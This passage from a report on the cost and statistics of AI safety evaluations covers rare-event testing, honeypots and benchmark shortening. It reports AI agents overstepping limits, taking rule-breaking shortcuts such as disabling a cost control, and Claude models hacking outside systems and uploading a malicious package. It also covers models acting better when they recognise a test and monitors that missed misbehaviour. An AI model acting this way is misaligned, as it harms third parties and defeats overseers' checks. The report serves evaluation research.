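Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, gave agents a narrower job whose result a program can check. The agent had to build a cheap test that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one. It received the scores and trajectories of seven models on SWE-bench Verified or on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It had up to 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to score them, and could try drafts on the same seven models. Afterward the researchers collected new answers from those seven models and from three the agent hadn't seen. They counted how often the cheap test put a pair of models in the same order as the expensive test, which random guessing would do half the time.

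The best of the ten tests, which Claude Opus 4.7 built for Terminal-Bench, ordered 69% of model pairs correctly. Five of the ten did worse than chance. On SWE-bench, a test built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven familiar models, but only 14% of pairs that included a new one. GLM-5.2's test ordered 75% of pairs of familiar models correctly while GLM-5.2 was adjusting the scoring weights, but the final version got only 55% right when the same models answered again. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tests are far from reliable substitutes for the expensive ones.

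Ten models give at most 45 pairs to compare, so each of these percentages is noisy. Newer agents would probably do better. Still, the design depends on someone having already paid to run the expensive benchmark on seven models. It saves money only from the next model onward, which is where several of the tests did worst. Both benchmarks measure capability, and there is no obvious reason to expect ranking to be easier for dispositions, where even the expensive test may be in doubt.

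### When the test is longer than the time available

Running tasks in parallel shortens the total, but it can't make any single run finish sooner. The calendar time for an evaluation is roughly

**setup + rounds × length of the longest run + review,**

where a round is a batch of runs that has to finish before the next can start. Suppose setup takes two days, review takes three, and the tester needs three rounds: a trial on a few tasks, the main runs, and a repeat after repairs. With three-hour runs, the evaluation takes less than six days. With five-day runs, like those METR allowed in its NanoGPT experiment, it takes 20.

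Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would still need 32 hours for a task that takes a person 160 hours. Faster models and chips would shorten that time, but lower computing prices alone would not.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half of the 20 that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Ten business days is about two calendar weeks, which leaves time for little more than two rounds of five-day runs.

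METR ran only a few of its own evaluations in those two weeks, including Sunlight, an open-ended research task in which the agent writes a report, and a budget version of the NanoGPT contest. It based its preliminary assessment mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. This was a sensible use of the time, but most of the new evidence came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

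Tests of dispositions need the extra rounds more than capability tests do. If an agent does something alarming in one run, the tester will want to vary the situation to find out why, and each variation that depends on the last result adds another round. If the first alarming run finishes two days before the planned release, the developer has to delay the release or go ahead without knowing why the agent did it.

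### What outside evaluators lack

Money is an obstacle for outside evaluators. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000, and argues that budget now limits academic groups, government institutes and journalists before technical ability does. But a grant wouldn't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, permission to publish, or trained staff.

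METR worked on Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The same terms applied to Mythos 5.2, and METR (2026) again relied on Anthropic for information and access to the model. METR recorded its observations on September 23 but published them on November 9, after completing a broader assessment of the company that drew on much more internal information.

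That broader assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that giving an evaluator better access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the result. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about much of what that evidence shows.

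Staff time limits coverage even for models that anyone can use. METR says it can't promise to measure every notable release, and as of its May update it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Early in the year it was hiring heavily and exploring tests of dispositions. Its progress report describes the simpler part of that work as sampling a model's behavior with tools such as Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic. The harder part is evaluation awareness, because models usually recognize a test and behave better in it. METR was considering highly realistic simulations but didn't know whether it could build them. It was also thinking about how companies could track worrying behavior in real use, which an outside group can't do without the companies' records.

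### Sharing the records of evaluations

Evaluators could do more with the same money and staff by reusing one another's runs. At present, a developer may pay for a set of benchmark runs, and then an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to repeat all or part of it. Hugging Face points out that most evaluators publish little more than a score, without the details of the scaffold, prompts and repeats that would let others build on the work.

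The proposed remedy is Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition. It provides a common format for evaluation records, software that checks records against that format, and converters for logs from widely used testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. A public collection holds results from dozens of contributors. If one group published the full grading record of a PaperBench run, another could spend its budget on a variation of the test instead of repeating the original.

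NAS-Bench-101, an older machine learning project, suggests how much computing can be saved by sharing results. It used more than 100 years of processor time to train a large set of neural network designs and record the results. Other researchers could then look up results that would otherwise have taken from one to more than 100 processor-hours per run. Detailed logs also help to find mistakes. HAL's team discovered from its logs that one scaffold was leaking benchmark data, and removed that scaffold.

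Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined, but it offers no calculation. The claim seems too strong for safety testing. A newly trained model has no earlier results to reuse, so its first evaluators still have to pay for new runs, usually when the answer is most urgent. Reuse worked for NAS-Bench-101 because its designs didn't change after the researchers recorded their results.

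Publishing everything can also damage a test. METR keeps some tasks private and uses only providers that retain no data, and publishing full trajectories would reveal much of those tasks. The danger is greater for tests of dispositions, because later models may be trained on the published trajectories and learn to recognize the test. Evaluators could share trajectories with each other under confidentiality agreements and publish only the scores, settings and costs. That would spare other testers from repeating many runs, but the public would again have to trust the evaluators' judgments of the agents' behavior.

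## How many runs does it take to find a rare dangerous behavior?

If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it at least once. Most of the cost of testing for rare behaviors comes from needing so many runs.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let p be the chance that the agent misbehaves in a single run. The chance that it behaves well in that run is 1 − p, and the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is

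(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a tester sees no misbehavior in n runs and wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the tester rejects any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean runs rule out a rate above about 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact number at 2,995 and compares it with eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through all 2,100 without a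 failure 12% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 81% of the time.

Here is what the clean runs would cost at three prices:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs | At $0.01 each | At $48.40 each | At $664 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $14,500 | $199,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $145,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $1.5 million | $20 million |
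| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $14.5 million | $199 million |

One cent is the price of a short question and answer. The other two prices are the average cost per task across all models and the average for tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve. Both come from a capability benchmark, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 by Li and colleagues, and are only stand-ins for the cost of a long disposition test. If caching cuts costs roughly eightfold, as estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 3,000 runs at the highest price would cost about $250,000 instead of $2 million.

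Even these run counts are optimistic, because they assume that the agent never misbehaves during the test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 misbehaves half as often as the 1-in-1,000 limit allows, but it would still misbehave at least once in 3,000 runs about 78% of the time. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to establish the same limit.

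### Why real tests need more runs

The limit of 3/n applies to the average rate across the situations in the test. Suppose a tester divides 3,000 runs equally among 100 situations and sees no misbehavior. The limit on the average rate is 1 in 1,000, but each situation had only 30 runs, so the limit for any one of them is about 1 in 10. An agent that misbehaved 5% of the time in one situation and never in the others would pass this test 21% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 in every situation would take 3,000 runs in each, or 300,000 in total.

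Comparing two models takes more runs than setting a limit for one. About 300 clean runs rule out a rate of 1 in 100. But Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 runs on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is 1 in 200 in a new model, down from 1 in 100 in the old one. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 37,000 runs per model, or $3.6 million for the pair at $48.40 a run.

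The formula also assumes independent runs, and repeats of the same situation tend to resemble each other. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with single prompts, each of which four models answered three times. In 81.7% of the pairings of a prompt with a model, no answer failed, while several prompts produced failures all three times. The standard correction divides the number of runs by

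1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per situation and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 runs are worth about 1,580 independent ones. This is an approximation, but Kaur shows that any positive correlation makes a misleadingly clean result more likely. Testers can also inflate n by miscounting. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, and an agent's run of 400 rounds is likewise one run.

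Testers also need more runs if the grader misses some misbehavior. If misbehavior occurs at rate p and the grader catches a fraction s of it, the tester detects it at rate sp and needs 3/(sp) clean runs. The Claude models that read SWE-bench trajectories for ImpossibleBench caught 42–65% of the shortcuts. At that sensitivity, a test that needs 3,000 runs with a perfect grader would need about 4,600 to 7,100. False alarms mostly add to staff time. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good runs would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 runs. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about three real cases among them, and staff would have to read every flagged run to find them.

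Testers first have to decide what counts as misbehavior. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave two small models each of 90 prompts 100 times. Gemma 3N E4B failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted as failures. It failed 11 times as often when answers that should have been refusals also counted, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent text was included too.

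### *Instrumental Choices*: a test with 1,680 runs

Some goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any other goal. Researchers therefore worry that capable agents will pursue them whatever their task, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts of this kind in realistic work.

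Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale back the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, an automatic cost control is about to end a training run, and the agent can save the run's progress with approved tools or disable the control. The agent learns most of this from policies, logs and notes in its files. Its instructions never mention the shortcut.

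The researchers wrote eight versions of each of seven tasks. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked. In other versions, the researchers made the rules vague, told the agent that it was being watched, raised the stakes, permitted the shortcut, or blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut would complete the task. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the computing environment to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

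It flagged 84 runs, and the researchers added two more after reading the records, for a total of 86, or 5.1%. The versions differed widely:

| Change to the environment | Compared with | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Baseline | +15.7 points (from 4 to 37 of 210 runs) |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 points |
| Rules made vague | Baseline | +4.8 points |
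| Success described as critical | Baseline | No change |
| Existential stakes added | Critical version | −0.5 points |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted version | −7.6 points |

Changing what the agent could achieve by taking the shortcut made a large difference, while urgent language made almost none. In PropensityBench the safe tool never worked, which may explain part of the high rates under pressure. The 5.1% doesn't measure only disobedience, because the published differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from the two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

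The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for two-thirds of the cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. A tester who built only the other four tasks would have found 13 cases in 960 runs, a rate of 1.4%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. By the rule of three, that rules out an average rate above about 1 in 56 on these tasks, which is a weak guarantee for an agent that many people will use. Each model had only three runs in any single situation.

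Uneven results also make comparisons less precise. The two Gemini models' combined rate was 14.8 points higher than that of the other eight. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would be roughly 11 to 19 points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead recalculated the gap on thousands of random resamples of the seven tasks, which gave an interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points. Repeating the same seven tasks more times would do little to narrow that wider interval.

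The researchers also had three AI models review the 86 cases. The review supported 83 of them, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure before taking the shortcut. A tester who stopped these runs after the first honest attempt would have recorded many of the agents as well behaved, which is some evidence for the earlier worry about ending runs early.

Reproducing the whole study costs about $300, or 18 cents a run, because the tasks are short. Each run was limited to 160 messages and 30 minutes of working time. The same design at $48.40 per run would cost about $81,000 and would still include too few runs to learn much about rates below 1 in 100 for any one model.

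### Tempting situations and natural rates

The blocked version shows how a tester can find a behavior with fewer runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shortcut, a tester needs about 156 runs at the baseline rate of 4 in 210, but only 16 at the blocked rate of 37 in 210. Such tests are commonly called honeypots. *AutoHoney*, a system that generates them inside real software projects, defines them as realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal.

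But 37 in 210 is not the rate at which these agents would take shortcuts in ordinary use. Working that out would require knowing how often real users' tasks have a blocked official procedure. If 1 task in 1,000 does, these situations would add about one shortcut per 5,700 tasks. If 1 in 20 does, they would add one per 114. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves warn against treating their results as estimates of risk in deployment. (Importance sampling also makes a rare event more frequent, but in a way that allows testers to correct for it afterward.)

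The rate in a honeypot can also depend on small details. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. When the researchers added a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, the count fell to 4 of 18. The reminder appears to have had a large effect, though the samples are small.

A honeypot provides little evidence if it is so tempting that acceptable models fail it almost as often as dangerous ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a test brings out bad behavior in 90% of attempts on a dangerous model and 10% on an acceptable one. One clean result on that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts would when testers are trying to tell whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If the acceptable model misbehaved in 85% of attempts instead, five clean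 results would provide less evidence than that single one. Testers can measure the dangerous model's rate on a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. The acceptable model's rate is harder to measure because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable.

### From one run to millions

Small rates matter because companies run the same agent so many times. The expected number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of runs. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs. It would pass a 3,000-run test 97% of the time. If customers then run it 2 million times a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 20 times a day.

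Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, consider a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 3 billion ordinary runs, which would cost $30 million at one cent per run or $145 billion at $48.40 per run.

Rates from real use depend on the unit being counted. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is normally one response from the model, so a 400-round run contains 400. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were spread evenly, about 4% of such runs would contain at least one. The real share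 is probably lower, since an agent that makes one attempt may make several in the same run. Still, no honeypot can provide a natural rate like this, although it includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught.

### What a clean test leaves open

A test that finds no dangerous behavior puts an upper limit on how often it occurs only in the situations the test covers. A model could behave perfectly in all of them and badly in a situation the testers never thought of, and more runs of the same test would not reveal it.

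Something like this happened to Anthropic. Four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

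Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs in that particular situation would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behavior, even though it was extremely rare across the full search.

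Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal the risk. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the recreated situations about 30% of the time.

Both numbers are approximate. The 80% comes from a simulation that Anthropic built after it knew what to look for, and a model may act differently when the setting really is simulated. The 1 in 69 million covers many kinds of transcript, and in most of them the model had no comparable opportunity. It also depends on how well Claude graded the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reading models' reasoning would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted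 its claim to be working in a simulation.

Extra runs also help little when a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. All the clean runs then have the same cause, so 3,000 of them are hardly better evidence than one. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, but transcripts don't show suspicions the model never wrote down.

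When a behavior is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur advises developers to state that clean results can't rule it out at that rate, and to identify the other evidence they are relying on. Kaur also advises against continuing to ask for larger benchmarks in these cases.

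## Can fewer or shorter runs give the same result?

Testers can reduce the cost of a capability test by using fewer tasks, repeating each task fewer times, or stopping runs before they finish. On agent benchmarks, each method has cut the work by between 13% and 70% with little effect on how the agents rank. Most of these savings disappear when the test is meant to show that a dangerous behavior is rare.

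### Fewer tasks

Researchers first tried this on tests made up of questions, where it worked extremely well. Hugging Face cites an analysis of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford University, in which 100 to 200 times less computing left the models in nearly the same order. (The analysis also led to Flash-HELM, a procedure that combines cheap and expensive tests.)

Many of these methods use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used the version

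P = σ(α · θ − β),

where P is the chance of a right answer. It extends the capability curve from the beginning of this subject to several abilities at once: θ lists the model's abilities, α sets how much the question depends on each of them, and β sets how hard the question is.

They estimated α and β from models that had already answered every question. They then grouped similar questions together and chose one from each group, for a total of 100. A new model answers only those 100. Its answers give an estimate of θ, and the formula then predicts its chance of answering each of the other questions correctly. In the simplest version, the estimated score is

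(right answers on the 100 + sum of the predicted chances on the rest) ÷ number of questions.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, the best variant had an average error of less than 2 percentage points. If a model gets 70 of the 100 questions right and the formula predicts an average of 68% on the other 13,900, the estimated score is (70 + 9,452) ÷ 14,000, or about 68%. More than 99% of that score comes from prediction, so its accuracy depends on the same kinds of questions being hard for the new model as for the older ones.

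Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) showed in *Anchor Points* why so few questions can be enough. Across 87 combinations of a model and a prompt, they found that confidence in the right answer to one question often rose and fell with confidence in the right answers to many others. Between 1 and 30 well-chosen questions ranked the combinations better than random samples did. They suggest using these questions as a quick check during development, not as a replacement for full benchmarks, and warn that the method can fail on a new model whose pattern of confidence differs from that of older ones.

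Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared several ways of choosing tasks from eight agent benchmarks, using results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The most reliable rule was to keep only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30–70% of the time.

The rule works because results on tasks of medium difficulty are the most informative. In item response theory, the information one result gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That equals 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and about 0.01 when p is 1%. If nearly every agent fails a task, the results can't show which agent is better. When Ndzomga chose only the hardest tasks, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.64, where 1 means an identical order. Random samples did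 well on average, but on one benchmark the worst sample had a correlation of 0.54, while the 30–70% rule averaged 0.92.

The last column below gives the rank correlation when Ndzomga chose the tasks using only agents that had joined the leaderboard earlier:

| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.97 |
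| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.97 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | 0.95 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.95 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.93 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.90 |

These reductions make a benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller, though Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5. If every task cost the same, they would save about $447 of a typical $723 per agent on the six benchmarks with cost data. The actual saving could be larger, because the rule drops the tasks that almost no agent solves, and failed runs tend to cost the most.

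Agent benchmarks shrink less partly because they start small. After a 100-fold cut, MMLU would still have 140 questions, while Terminal-Bench would have less than one task. Agent tasks also have less in common with one another. Results on two tasks from the same benchmark had an average correlation of only 0.03 to 0.30, so one task can rarely stand in for many. Vivek and colleagues could use a model's exact confidence in each answer, while most agent runs provide only a pass or a fail. Hugging Face points out that every remaining task needs a long run whose result varies by chance.

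Ndzomga predicted agents' rankings much more reliably than their scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when leaving out one agent at a time. That share fell to 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores for such agents were worse than guessing the average, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter when testers need to make absolute claims about capability.

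The filter also requires about 5 to 10 agents to attempt every task before anyone can choose among them. It failed on SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. A big jump in capability can also push success rates on the chosen tasks above 70%, and the tester then has to go back to the full benchmark. That is most likely with a new leading model, the kind safety testers most need to examine.

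### Fewer repeats

A tester who runs every task ten times uses as many runs on tasks the agent always solves as on those it solves half the time. Adaptive methods use the results so far to decide which tasks are worth running again.

They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which success rates seem plausible before the test. For a single task, a common choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After r successes in n runs, the updated distribution is

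Beta(a + r, b + n − r),

and its average is (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n). Setting a = b = 1 treats every rate as equally plausible. Three successes in four runs then give an average of 67%, with a 97% chance that the true rate is between about 25% and 96%. After 75 successes in 100 runs, the average is 75% and the range has narrowed to about 65–83%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once this range is narrow enough. It uses a Beta distribution for each task and a second model for the benchmark as a whole. The second model assumes the tasks' success rates cluster around a common average, so results on one task improve the estimates for the others. By default, its prior puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%.

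As results come in, optstop recalculates the 97% range for the overall rate. It stops the test when the range is narrower than 5 percentage points or has almost stopped shrinking. It stops repeating individual tasks under a similar rule.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which included mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and writing exercises, but no agent tasks. Each setting had about 200 items, repeated ten times. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting and then worked out where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57–97% of the trials, and the resulting scores differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

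The percentage of trials saved depends on how many were originally planned. With pass-or-fail scoring, optstop removed 59–84% of the trials, which still left roughly 320 to 820. *Instrumental Choices*, the study of shortcuts described earlier, gave each model only 168 runs. A test that small leaves much less to cut, and Pilditch acknowledges that this is true of smaller plans in general.

When the success rate is near zero, optstop can stop too early, because a long series of failures may narrow the range before a rare success has had much chance to occur. So when the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, which means the range has to shrink to 1 point instead of 5.

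Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%, or 13 successes in 2,000 trials. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. Adding it brought the estimate down to 0.8%, but the program then ran 910 trials, so the saving fell from 94% of the trials to about 55%. Stricter versions used 1,590 to 1,920 trials for little extra accuracy.

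In that experiment, the safeguard applied to estimates below 10%, but the default limit is 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above that limit, so a tester using the default might not have been protected when it was needed. The safeguard also works only near zero, so a tester measuring dispositions has to score misbehavior as 1 and good behavior as 0. If good behavior were scored as 1, a rate of 99.9% would never trigger the safeguard.

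Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use the same Beta updating to decide which task to run next. The tester chooses a threshold pass rate and wants to know how many tasks the agent passes more often than that. For each task, the method calculates the probability g that the agent's pass rate is above the threshold. The uncertainty from that task is g(1 − g), and the next run goes to the task where it should reduce this uncertainty the most.

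Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate, and an agent has passed one task in all ten runs and a second task in five of ten. With a uniform prior, the probability that the pass rate is above 50% is 99.95% for the first task and 50% for the second. Another run of the first task would add almost no information about which side of the threshold its pass rate is on, so under this method the tester runs the second task next.

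Kher and colleagues tried this method on 15 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and on 27 questions from GAIA. The method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than an equal split to estimate how many tasks were above the threshold. In a separate simulation that compared two systems, it picked the better one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for an equal split with the same small budget. The method has no stopping rule, so the tester still has to set the budget.

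The method saved nothing when used to count how many of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench the model refused more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of them nearly every time, and confirming that each refusal rate was above 95% took many repeats. With a threshold of 80% or lower, a few repeats were enough for most requests, and the method saved 54–84%.

Running every task only once is riskier than either method. On GAIA, the agent appeared able to answer 17 of the 27 questions after a single pass, but repeated runs indicated that it passed only about 6 of them more than 90% of the time. Broadwater found a similar problem in safety tests, where models with similar scores on three answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.

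### Shorter runs

Even with fewer runs, each one may take hundreds of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens runs by stopping them once the result is predictable.

They illustrate the idea with an agent that had to fix a bug in a software library, where a function returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. By step 20 it had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it made the correct change. It then spent 22 more steps on testing without changing the source code again. An observer who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run at step 23 of 45 and recorded the same result. That would have avoided about half the steps and, if the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step, roughly 73% of the input tokens.

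EarlyEval uses two small classifiers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, it converts the trajectory so far into several hundred numbers. Some describe the agent's behavior, such as how many files it has edited, whether tests have failed, and whether it keeps repeating the same action. Others summarize the trajectory's text or, where a correct solution is available, measure how closely the agent's work overlaps with it. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

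Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 21,000 completed runs from three benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they had 7,805 runs by 16 agents, which all used the same scaffold but different models. To test the method on each agent, they trained classifiers only on the other 15 agents' runs, then calculated where those classifiers would have stopped that agent's runs.

The tester chooses how confident a classifier has to be before it can stop a run. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice had these effects:

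| Required confidence | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63.4% | 4.1 points |
| 85% | 51.8% | 2.9 points |
| 95% | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 16.6% | 0.6 points |

At 95%, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of the runs early and predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly. It saved 33% of input tokens, which is a larger percentage than it saved in steps, because the last steps of a run involve the most re-reading. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.991 across the 16 agents, and 13 of them kept the same rank.

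The classifiers worked less well on unfamiliar scaffolds. On TerminalBench, when the training data included no runs with the same scaffold, only 69% of predicted successes were correct at the recommended setting, compared with 92% of predicted failures. Using the failure classifier alone saved about 13% of the steps. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated testing during development, but say published scores should still come from complete runs. EarlyEval also can't help with the first tests on a new benchmark, because there are no finished runs to train the classifiers on.

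A developer might combine all three approaches. If the task filter removed 58% of the tasks, adaptive repeats removed 43% of the remaining runs, and early stopping removed 26% of what was left, the cost would fall to 0.42 × 0.57 × 0.74, or about 18% of the original. The $40,000 capability test from the first example would cost around $7,100. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the filter keeps tasks of middling difficulty. Those tasks are likely to have the least predictable results, which would leave less for the other two methods to cut.

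### Do the savings carry over to dispositions?

Fewer runs can give the same result if the behavior is common in the test. In Anthropic's recreated cybersecurity exercise, for example, the rate of harmful actions was about 80% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30% for two newer models. Detecting a difference that large takes about ten runs per model, compared with the 37,000 needed to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Adaptive repeats should work well when the behavior is common and the difference is this large.

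For rare behavior, the tester usually needs an upper limit on the rate, and a correct ranking doesn't provide one. Suppose three agents misbehave once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs, and a shortened test detects only a tenth of the cases. Given enough runs, it would still rank the agents correctly, but the worst one would appear to misbehave only once in 1,000 runs. Small errors in the score also matter more when the behavior is rare. EarlyEval's average error of 1.1 percentage points is small compared with a success rate of 70%, but it is 11 times as large as a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000.

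The task filter would defeat much of the purpose of a disposition test. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut rate was about 10% on the three worst tasks and 1.4% on the other four. Both rates are far below 30%, so a tester would have to lower the range considerably to keep any tasks. Keeping only the three worst would cut the cost by more than half and would probably still show that the two Gemini models were the worst, but a new model that misbehaved only on the other four would pass. Although tasks on which every earlier model behaved well are uninformative about those models, misbehavior by a new model would be most surprising there.

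Adaptive stopping still requires many clean runs to establish a low limit. With a uniform prior, about 70 clean runs are enough for a 97% range 5 percentage points wide, which is optstop's usual target. A range of 0.1 points takes about 3,500. Optstop also can't report an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, however many clean runs the tester adds, because its model sets a minimum estimated rate of 0.25%, or 1 in 400, for each task to keep the calculations stable.

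Choosing tasks adaptively has the same weakness. After ten clean runs in one situation, a uniform prior gives only about a 1% probability that the misbehavior rate there is below 1 in 1,000. Raising that probability to 95% takes the usual 3,000 or so clean runs in every situation where the agent behaves well. There are therefore no easy situations to skip, much as JailbreakBench had few easy requests to skip at the 95% threshold. The method would be more useful for learning about situations that have already produced misbehavior.

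Stopping a test at the first sign of misbehavior can save a lot of money, but mainly on agents that fail. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 runs at $48.40 each and will reject the agent the first time it does something dangerous. An agent that misbehaves once in 100 runs will be rejected after about 100 runs on average, at a cost of $4,840 instead of $145,200. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of getting through all 3,000, so the tester will usually pay the full $145,200.

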